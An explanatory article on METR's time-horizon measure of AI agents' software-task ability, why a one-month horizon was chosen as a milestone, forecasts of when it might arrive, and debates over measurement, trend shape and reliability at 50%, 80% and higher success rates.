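# The one-month task horizon as a milestone for automating software and AI research

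## What the one-month horizon measures and why a month was chosen

An AI system reaches the one-month horizon, a milestone in AI progress, when it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly 167 hours. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, proposed the milestone in March 2025 because it could not rule out that such a system would transform society or be able to cause catastrophic harm.

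The one-month milestone is a point on a scale that METR had to build. Most AI tests report the share of questions a system gets right, which means little outside the test and stops being informative once the best systems approach 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed human working time as a common unit. It ranks tasks by how long they take people, then finds the length at which a given AI starts to fail more often than it succeeds.

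### How METR measures a time horizon

The 2025 collection held 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from one minute to thirty hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering problems that all count as eight hours long. In a three-second task, a person picks out the shell script from four file names. In a 56-minute task, the person writes a program that converts data from one format to another, and has to infer the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the person makes a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. A program scores every task.

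METR then timed professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, as they did the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, called human baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 21 HCAST tasks without a human baseline, METR used its researchers' estimates.

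AI agents attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a language model plus software that lets it run commands and read the results. METR marked every attempt as a pass or a fail, with a human-level score as the cutoff where a task had graded marks, and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. A factor of five implies a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). With that β, an agent with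 a two-hour horizon would pass about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

A single number like h is a fair summary only if longer tasks are harder for AI. They were in this collection, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success rates. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes.

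The one-month horizon is about 167 human working hours, which is a 2,000-hour work year divided by twelve. A computer running day and night for a calendar month would log about 730. The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long it takes an AI. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work between them. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

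The longest task in the 2025 collection took thirty hours, less than a fifth of the 167 working hours in a month. The one-month horizon was therefore originally an extrapolation, with a central estimate of mid-2029, and the reasons for choosing a month came from outside the data. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Ngo's one-month AGI

METR gave two reasons for choosing a month. One came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a matter of degree. Ngo defines a t-AGI as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures, and a one-hour AGI has to sit exams and handle most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI has to be able to found a startup,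 become proficient in a new field, write something as large as a new operating system and make novel scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI has to do "basically everything", because Ngo thinks longer projects almost always break down into parts that people can do without the full context.

Ngo's case for using time as the scale rests mostly on intuitions about coherence. People find it hard to stay on course over long periods, even though evolution presumably selected for it. Language models drift further from their training data in longer episodes, and training them on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time.

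Kwa and colleagues write that a one-month AGI would "necessarily exceed human performance" at things like building large applications, founding startups and making discoveries. This is true by definition, because Ngo's list sets out what a system must do to count as a one-month AGI. The list cannot be used to predict what a system could do if its one-month horizon came from a different test. METR's test differs in both what it covers and the level of performance it requires.

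A one-month horizon on software tasks covers a much narrower range of work than one-month AGI, and METR acknowledges in a footnote that its forecasts concern only the former. METR adds that abilities in different areas have tended to rise together, so such a system may still be "significantly generally capable". Its later measurements give that inference mixed support. Horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but from different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A system with a one-month horizon on software could therefore have a horizon three orders of magnitude shorter, or about ten minutes, on some other tasks.

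Requiring an AI to succeed half the time is closer to requiring it to beat experts than it sounds, because the people METR hired also failed often. Of their 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the AI scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate that these people had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI with a one-month horizon would be far beyond them on this measure, though it might still lack other abilities.

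Task length is also an odd measure of ability. The forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that human intelligence seems "horizon-agnostic", since plenty of bad writers finish very long books. A commenter on Ngo's post compared two tasks that each take a person about a month. One was summarising a 10,000-page book, which the commenter expected AI to manage soon. The other was designing a new kind of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. That had taken the commenter a month or two, much of it spent developing concepts that existed nowhere on the internet. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of all one-month tasks at once, but expected this to happen over a shorter period than someone without the framework would guess. METR's rule about work that splits into independent pieces excludes some tasks like the book summary, but it is still unclear how many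 of the remaining tasks resemble the lidar design.

### A month as onboarding

METR also chose a month because new employees take about that long to settle in and start producing something of value. By this argument, an AI that can complete a month-long task could pick up context the way an employee does, and so take on work that requires knowing a particular company or code base, as well as work that any competent outsider could do.

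One month is a rough figure. Kwa and colleagues quote a source according to which onboarding "can last from a few weeks to more than a year", and they add that employees often become useful midway through. The same reasoning would support a horizon of three or six months.

An outsider can do METR's tasks from written instructions, so the measured task lengths reflect the speed of what METR calls a low-context worker, such as a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. If that ratio held at every length, a task that takes an outsider one month (167 hours) would take an insider 9 to 33 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic think familiarity matters less on longer tasks, because there is time to acquire it along the way. That seems right for people,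 but for AI it was a conjecture in 2025, since no task in the collection was long enough to include weeks of learning.

Most months-long human work also requires collaboration, while METR's tasks are all self-contained, as METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the limits of the measure. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. METR concluded that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve an agent going back and forth with a human. A one-month horizon has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale.

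### Other thresholds

Forecasters who wanted a threshold for something more definite than "possibly transformative" have mostly chosen horizons other than one month. Lifland and Jurkovic each set a threshold for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and cheaper. Both required 80% success. Jurkovic, who also co-wrote the METR paper, put the required horizon at 1.5 months, with an 80% range of 16 to 4,000 hours. He reasoned in part that people themselves score a horizon of only 90 minutes, and that an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues.

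Lifland started from real work and guessed a horizon of six months, because an AI that fairly consistently does six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects. For METR's kind of task, Lifland raised the figure to ten years, because real projects give poor feedback and because the human baselines came from competent newcomers, who are slower than the best engineers with full context. The 80% range on the ten-year figure runs from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland and a co-author, working from the same data for the same forecast, gave estimates that differed by a factor of eighty.

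The same forecast has a second method, whose first milestone is 80% success on one-month coding tasks with clear instructions, automatic tests and changes of up to 10,000 lines of code. After that, the AI still has to handle much larger code bases, vague goals without tests, several interacting projects and the particular work of an AI company, and do it all cheaply and fast. Lifland put significantly more weight on this method, preferring to model each gap separately rather than account for them all with one very long horizon.

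The AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder in its next model. An AI reaches that level when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's trend and a guess about which horizon matches an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median guess was three years at 80% success, but he cut it to one year a few months later, in April 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the cut to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a model from Anthropic. Even one year at 80% success is a much higher requirement than METR's month. If 80% horizons stay four to six times shorter than 50% ones, it corresponds to a 50% horizon of four to six years, about six doublings past one month.

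OpenAI set a far lower bar, for a supervised system. In October 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company declared the first goal met on 6 September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that does clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. An AI that needs such help can still be a good intern, but OpenAI's "few days" are not comparable with METR's 167 hours, because METR's measure requires the agent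 to work alone.

The table gives all lengths in human working time.

| Set by | Milestone | Length of task | Success rate | Main reason for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Possibly transformative AI | 1 month | 50% | Ngo's one-month AGI; onboarding of new employees |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 1.5 months | 80% | People score only about 90 minutes on the same tests |
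| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 10 years (6 months on real work) | 80% | Tests leave out poor feedback; human baselines are slow |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | 1 year (earlier 3) | 80% | Impression of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Research intern | A few days | None in the definition | Useful work under human direction |

### When no horizon is long enough

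By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and "even unclear whether any finite value would" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The difficulty comes from an argument built into their own model. Eventually some AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, and a horizon of four years, or even forty, seems wrong for such a system. If its success rate stays above 50% at every task length, h has no finite value. On that view, the trend must at some point rise towards infinity, and the Automated Coder could arrive at any horizon along the way. METR called this a good argument in its January note.

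Lifland and Jurkovic raised a complication in 2025. METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds at a task, regardless of how well people would have done, and human baseliners also fail more often as tasks get longer. An AI could outperform every engineer and still succeed less often on longer tasks. In that case h would be finite, though perhaps enormous, and neither version gives a number.

The August update added two ways to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive without choosing a horizon. The one the forecasters favour uses uplift, here the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. In its simple form, the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially (an uplift of 1 means no speedup) and extends that growth until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling of the excess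 over 1 every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. For present uplift, Kokotajlo drew on a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and an internal Anthropic survey with a geometric mean of 4. METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, while Kokotajlo suspects that employees overestimate. Using 1.2 in the same formula delays the date by a year, to about May 2029, and using 4 brings it forward to about September 2027.

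The other new method uses revenue. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks to score AI capabilities. They extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it had just automated its coding. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as the share of its computing power that a company uses to serve customers.

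They gave uplift the most weight because they were more certain of its value at the Automated Coder milestone than of the matching horizon or revenue, although the horizon is easier to measure. All three methods produced similar dates, which they found "somewhat encouraging". This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured the views they already held.

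In November the group relied even less on the time horizon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) turned to the point at which AI could replace a company's human researchers as well as its coders. Its simple forecasts extrapolated research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), self-reported uplift, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated to various degrees. None of them started from a required time horizon.

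## When the one-month horizon would arrive

Predicting when models will reach a one-month horizon requires an estimate of how fast the horizon grows. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and the fitted slope corresponded to a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the line each time.

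### The 2025 projection

If a model has a horizon of h hours and the doubling time is T, a one-month horizon follows at

date = release date + T × log₂(167 / h)

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about 50 minutes. A work-month is 200 times as long, or 7.6 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach one work-month after about 1,580 days (four years and four months), in June 2029.

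The date depends more on the doubling time than on the 50-minute starting horizon. If the 50 minutes is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, just under seven months. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by 7.6, the number of doublings needed, so the interval of 166 to 240 days is enough by itself to spread the date from August 2028 to March 2030. Kwa and colleagues also trust the doubling time more than the starting horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard AI finds them, so a sample that happens to include easier tasks raises every model's horizon together and leaves the growth rate roughly unchanged.

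The choice of starting model also makes some difference. OpenAI's o3 came out two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a time horizon of 110 minutes, well above the long-run trend line. Starting from o3, the horizon would reach one month in December 2028 at the same pace.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the one-month horizon would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031, although they give mid-2030 as the late end in their discussion section. In their sensitivity analysis, they varied the sample of tasks and attempts, along with technical choices such as how to weight the tasks and fit the trend line. The analysis left out two bigger unknowns, which they acknowledge: whether results on these tasks carry over to real work, and whether the trend will change.

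Progress already showed signs of speeding up, with a doubling time of 143 days among 2024 models alone. At that pace, the one-month horizon would arrive in February 2028 counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or November 2027 counting from o3. The METR researchers' own extrapolation of the recent pace also gave a date in 2027. In early 2025, the long-run and recent trends therefore gave dates well over a year apart, and a dozen models were not much data for choosing between them.

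### How the projection has fared

Growth since then has been closer to the faster trend, though this was not obvious at first. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that heavy spending on reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts) had not brought an eight-hour horizon by that summer, as some had argued it might. The doubling time had been about 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so growth had sped up but without a very large jump.

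In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, a revised collection of 228 tasks, and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

Some of that speed came from the new tasks. On the old collection, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days for a largely overlapping set of models. The revision cut the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new collection better overall, but changing the tasks moved the doubling time by a fifth, so small differences between trends may not mean much.

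In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) revised a prediction made less than two months earlier. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for the possibility that growth had sped up and predicted 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By 5 March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

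METR published its next large measurement on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days) and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on TH2, a collection with longer and harder tasks. The figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and METR's tests of judgment gave less favorable results. Some coverage rounded the result up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

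Cotra's January forecast has therefore held up much better than the March revision. Twenty-seven hours is close to the original median and far below 100. The comparison is imperfect because Cotra was forecasting results on the older kind of task and TH2 is harder, so the same models might have scored higher on additional tasks of the older kind. Still, the March revision looks like an overreaction, since it rested largely on one very noisy measurement.

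The 2025 projection was too slow. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025 and doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by 20 November 2026. The measured horizon was 27 hours, nearly four times as long. Even doubling every 143 days would have produced only 18 hours.

A one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would arrive nine and a half months after the release of the 27-hour model, and at the old pace of 207 days, 18 months after. METR was testing public models, so the 27-hour model was released no later than 20 November 2026. Counting from that date, the one-month horizon would arrive in September 2027 at the fast pace or May 2028 at the slow one. An earlier release would make both dates earlier by the same amount. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times. These dates are calculated from METR's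 published numbers and are not METR forecasts.

| Doubling time from | Models covered | Doubling time | Time from 27 to 167 hours | One-month horizon by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 18 months | May 2028 |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 143 days | 12 months | December 2027 |
| METR, TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 11 months | October 2027 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, TH2 | As reported in November 2026 | About 110 days | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
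| METR, TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 8 months | July 2027 |

Even the slowest row is more than a year earlier than the June 2029 of the original calculation.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by February 2026 it was running out of them. TH1.1 had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, according to Cotra, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% interval on the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the top of that interval implies a one-month horizon by the end of July 2026, which has already passed, and the bottom implies one by November 2027.

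Data on how long humans take are just as sparse. METR had usable human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that are eight hours or longer. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Timing people on month-long tasks would be very expensive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. At that rate, timing four one-month tasks would take about 2,700 hours of skilled work, more than METR's whole 2025 timing effort, and many of the attempts would fail.

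Two reanalyses from late 2026 test how much these weaknesses matter, each for a different part of the estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the human times. METR's method treats the length of a task as exactly known, even when it comes from a couple of successful attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these lengths through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. An error in the same direction on every task, as large as the typical difference in speed between people, would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

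The two findings are consistent. If everyone METR timed was twice as fast as the right comparison group, every task is twice as long as its label and every horizon doubles, so the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. If the same error, a factor of 2.3, applies to TH2, the 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. That is 1.2 doublings in either direction, which at the current pace moves the one-month date by a little over four months either way.

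The true horizons may be higher than METR's estimates, because METR's average task times leave out people who worked for hours and failed. When ErnestScribbler accounted for those failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, enough to bring the one-month horizon forward by one or two months.

An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public data. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than their labels suggest, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. Kwa and colleagues suspected a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source software whose lengths were estimated rather than timed. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, possibly because the estimates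 were too low for the easier repairs.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, examined a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible formula. In its simpler version it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the ability of the AI and β is a slope common to all the systems. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's approach makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve built from several pieces, and required only that it never fall.

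The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, which means 25-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 3-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The new models also predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight-line version on all twelve scores Nguyen and Fithian used.

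This barely affects the recent trend. Most of the gain in accuracy came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the old and new fits are nearly the same for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they found that their estimates of ability (the α in the formula), once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizons.

Extending the trend to one month assumes that ability keeps growing at the same rate and that f stays straight out to 167 hours. Several years of data support the first assumption, but the data Nguyen and Fithian analysed stopped at about 30 hours, and they see no prior reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. If f has another flat stretch between 30 and 167 hours, the horizon could jump to a month after a modest improvement in models. If it has a steep stretch, the horizon could take a long time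 to reach a month even as models kept improving.

### Faster or slower than exponential

Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project argue that horizons must eventually rise to infinity. Horizons that double at a constant rate would never reach infinity, but they could if each doubling took less time than the one before. If each took 10% less time, for example, infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first.

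The forecast depends heavily on how much less time each doubling takes than the one before. If the first doubling after Claude 3.7 Sonnet takes 207 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches one month in April 2028 and becomes infinite in October 2030. With a 20% reduction, those dates move to June 2027 and December 2027. METR points out that there is little data on how sharply growth will speed up, and that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are highly sensitive to this assumption.

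Cotra gives a more concrete reason to expect a bend at about one month. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long project into a design document and a set of components, and projects that take years can nearly always be split. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably handles 80 hours might make progress on a project of any size, with other agents doing the planning and record-keeping. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, f would go flat somewhere past a week. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, because that time grows much more slowly than one person's working time once a job can be shared.

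Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. I can't answer that objection for projects whose design keeps changing, but many ordinary software projects have stable designs.

The main argument for slower growth is that computing power will become harder to increase. Task horizons have grown exponentially, but so has the computing power developers use for each generation of models. Early increases were cheap, while later ones require new power stations and a noticeable share of world chip production. If horizons grow in proportion to computing power, halving the growth rate of computing power would double the horizon's doubling time.

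A related worry is that recent progress was fast because of a one-time change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Expanding this training from a small part of the budget to a large one gives a burst of progress, but after that the training can grow only as fast as the budget does. Epoch AI adds that the acceleration may be weaker on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

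The horizon data show no slowdown so far. METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It also rejected S-shaped curves, because the early part of one looks just like an exponential and tiny changes in the data greatly change where the plateau falls. That is a good reason not to forecast a plateau from the data, but it is not evidence that there won't be one.

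The dispute now matters less for the one-month horizon than it did in 2025, because so few doublings remain. With a starting horizon of 27 hours and an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, the one-month horizon would arrive in about eight months if each doubling took 20% less time than the last, and in about eleven months if each took 20% more. Kokotajlo's Automated Coder threshold of one year at 80% success is roughly six doublings further on, and would arrive in 15 months under the first assumption and nearly six years under the second.

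## Whether 50% success is enough

The success rate in a 50% horizon is an average over different tasks of the same length. A model's chance of success on any one task is often far from 50%, because it tends to pass or fail the same tasks every time. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours that Cotra counted in TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.6 reliably solved four, solved ten in only some of its attempts, and never solved the other five. According to METR, GPT-5, which has a horizon of two and a quarter hours, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

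Nguyen and Fithian found the same consistency throughout METR's data. If a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length, and each attempt were independent, all of its attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. They actually had the same result 83% of the time.

This makes a 50% success rate more useful to companies that know which month-long jobs an AI does reliably. They can give the AI those jobs and keep the rest, while other companies have to check everything it does.

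### Why METR reports 50%

METR reports the 50% horizon mainly because it is the easiest to measure. With the typical slope from 2025 (a β of about 0.86), an error of one percentage point in a model's success rate moves its 50% horizon by about 5%. At high success rates, the curve of success rate against task length is so flat that mistaking 98% for 99% changes the horizon by a factor of 2.3.

Faulty tasks also distort estimates more at high success rates. If three of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were broken, so that even correct work failed, a perfect AI would fail 1.3% of the tasks and appear to fall short of 99%. METR adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Kwa and colleagues thought their data could not support a confident estimate even at 95%.

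### The 80% horizon

The data do support estimates at 80%. The 80% horizons of 2025 were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled at almost exactly the same pace, every 204 days. GPT-5 fitted this pattern in August 2025, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report on the model cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

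Claude Opus 4.6 did not fit this pattern. In February 2026, METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%, a factor of 14. METR (2026) explained in March that a penalty term in its fitting method had mistakenly made every curve slightly too shallow, which accounted for some of that gap. After the correction, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, still more than ten times the original 80% figure.

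The gap may have widened, but the evidence is weak. The 12-hour estimate is so uncertain that the factor could be anywhere from 5 to 63. METR also derives both horizons from a single two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement. When a model improves on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis also gives a reason to doubt that the gap is growing. When they replaced METR's separate slope for each model with a shared one, predictions for held-out tasks improved on 11 of their 12 scores. If all models do share a slope, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for each model, and the measured differences in that ratio are mostly noise. A factor of five therefore still seems the best guess, with ten as a reasonable pessimistic case.

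### Reliability on shorter tasks

An AI with a one-month horizon would be more reliable on shorter tasks, but how much more depends on the shape of the success curve. On METR's logistic curve, the horizon at success rate p is

t = 167 × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β) hours

If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the one-month 50% horizon, it is 33 hours. The same curve then gives about 5.5 hours at 95% and about 50 minutes at 99%, so an AI that completed half of month-long projects would still fail about one in a hundred tasks that take a person 50 minutes.

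The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve that gives longer horizons at these rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

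p = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, one with a 50% chance of finishing a month's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two months' work. An agent that succeeds half the time on 167-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 54 hours, 95% on tasks of about 12 hours and 99% on tasks of about 2.4 hours.

Ord proposed that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that failing any of them fails the whole task. That would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. It would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace, since halving the chance of failure per minute doubles both. Ord's curve has one parameter instead of METR's two and fitted the 2025 data about as well, though Ord had not formally compared the two curves.

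In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds an exponent k:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original curve. When k is below 1, the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6.

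The hazard rate can fall even if agents don't recover from their mistakes. Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, so most of the attempts that last into the later hours are at easy tasks. Such a mixture would also explain the 83% agreement between repeated attempts.

There is separate evidence that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that an early version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating failed actions in 12 of 31, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. Yet k has barely changed as models have improved, so it is probably a poor measure of this ability.

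The table compares the three curves for an AI with a one-month horizon.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with the 80% horizon five times shorter | 33 hours | 5.5 hours | 50 minutes |
| Constant hazard | 54 hours | 12 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 25 hours | 2.2 hours | 9 minutes |

At 80% the estimates differ by a factor of about two, and at 99% by a factor of 17. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before looking at the data. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon was one twentieth of the logistic curve's, a bigger difference than in the table. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

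### Checking and retrying

A 50% success rate is enough for many purposes if failures are easy to spot. A company can run the agent several times and keep a version that passes. Someone trying to break into a computer system needs only one method that works. METR wanted a warning point for transformative or catastrophic effects, and 50% is a sensible rate for that.

A 50% success rate is also fairly high by human standards, since the people METR timed often failed too. Their success rate falls more slowly than an AI's as tasks get longer, though. Ord noted that people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would give only 6%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with human reliability at each task length instead of using a fixed 50% threshold, and finds much steeper growth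 on that measure. This is a better way to judge whether AI has overtaken people, but knowing that a person might also have failed is little help to a customer who needs a working product.

Retrying helps less than the 50% figure suggests, because failures cluster on particular tasks. If the AI had a 50% chance of solving every month-long task on each attempt, six attempts would solve 98% of them. But GPT-5 always solved a third of its two-hour tasks, never solved another third, and solved the rest half the time. If month-long tasks divide the same way, six attempts would solve 66% of them, and more attempts could not raise that above 67%.

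The time needed to check the AI's work makes this worse. A person would need 167 hours to do the task by hand. If the AI's own time doesn't count and a failed attempt is useless, checking the first attempt saves time on average as long as the check takes less than about 83 hours. After one failure, the task is probably one that the AI never solves, so a second attempt has only a one in six chance of succeeding, and the limit drops to 28 hours. Reviewing a month's worth of unfamiliar code could easily take longer than that, unless good automatic tests already exist.

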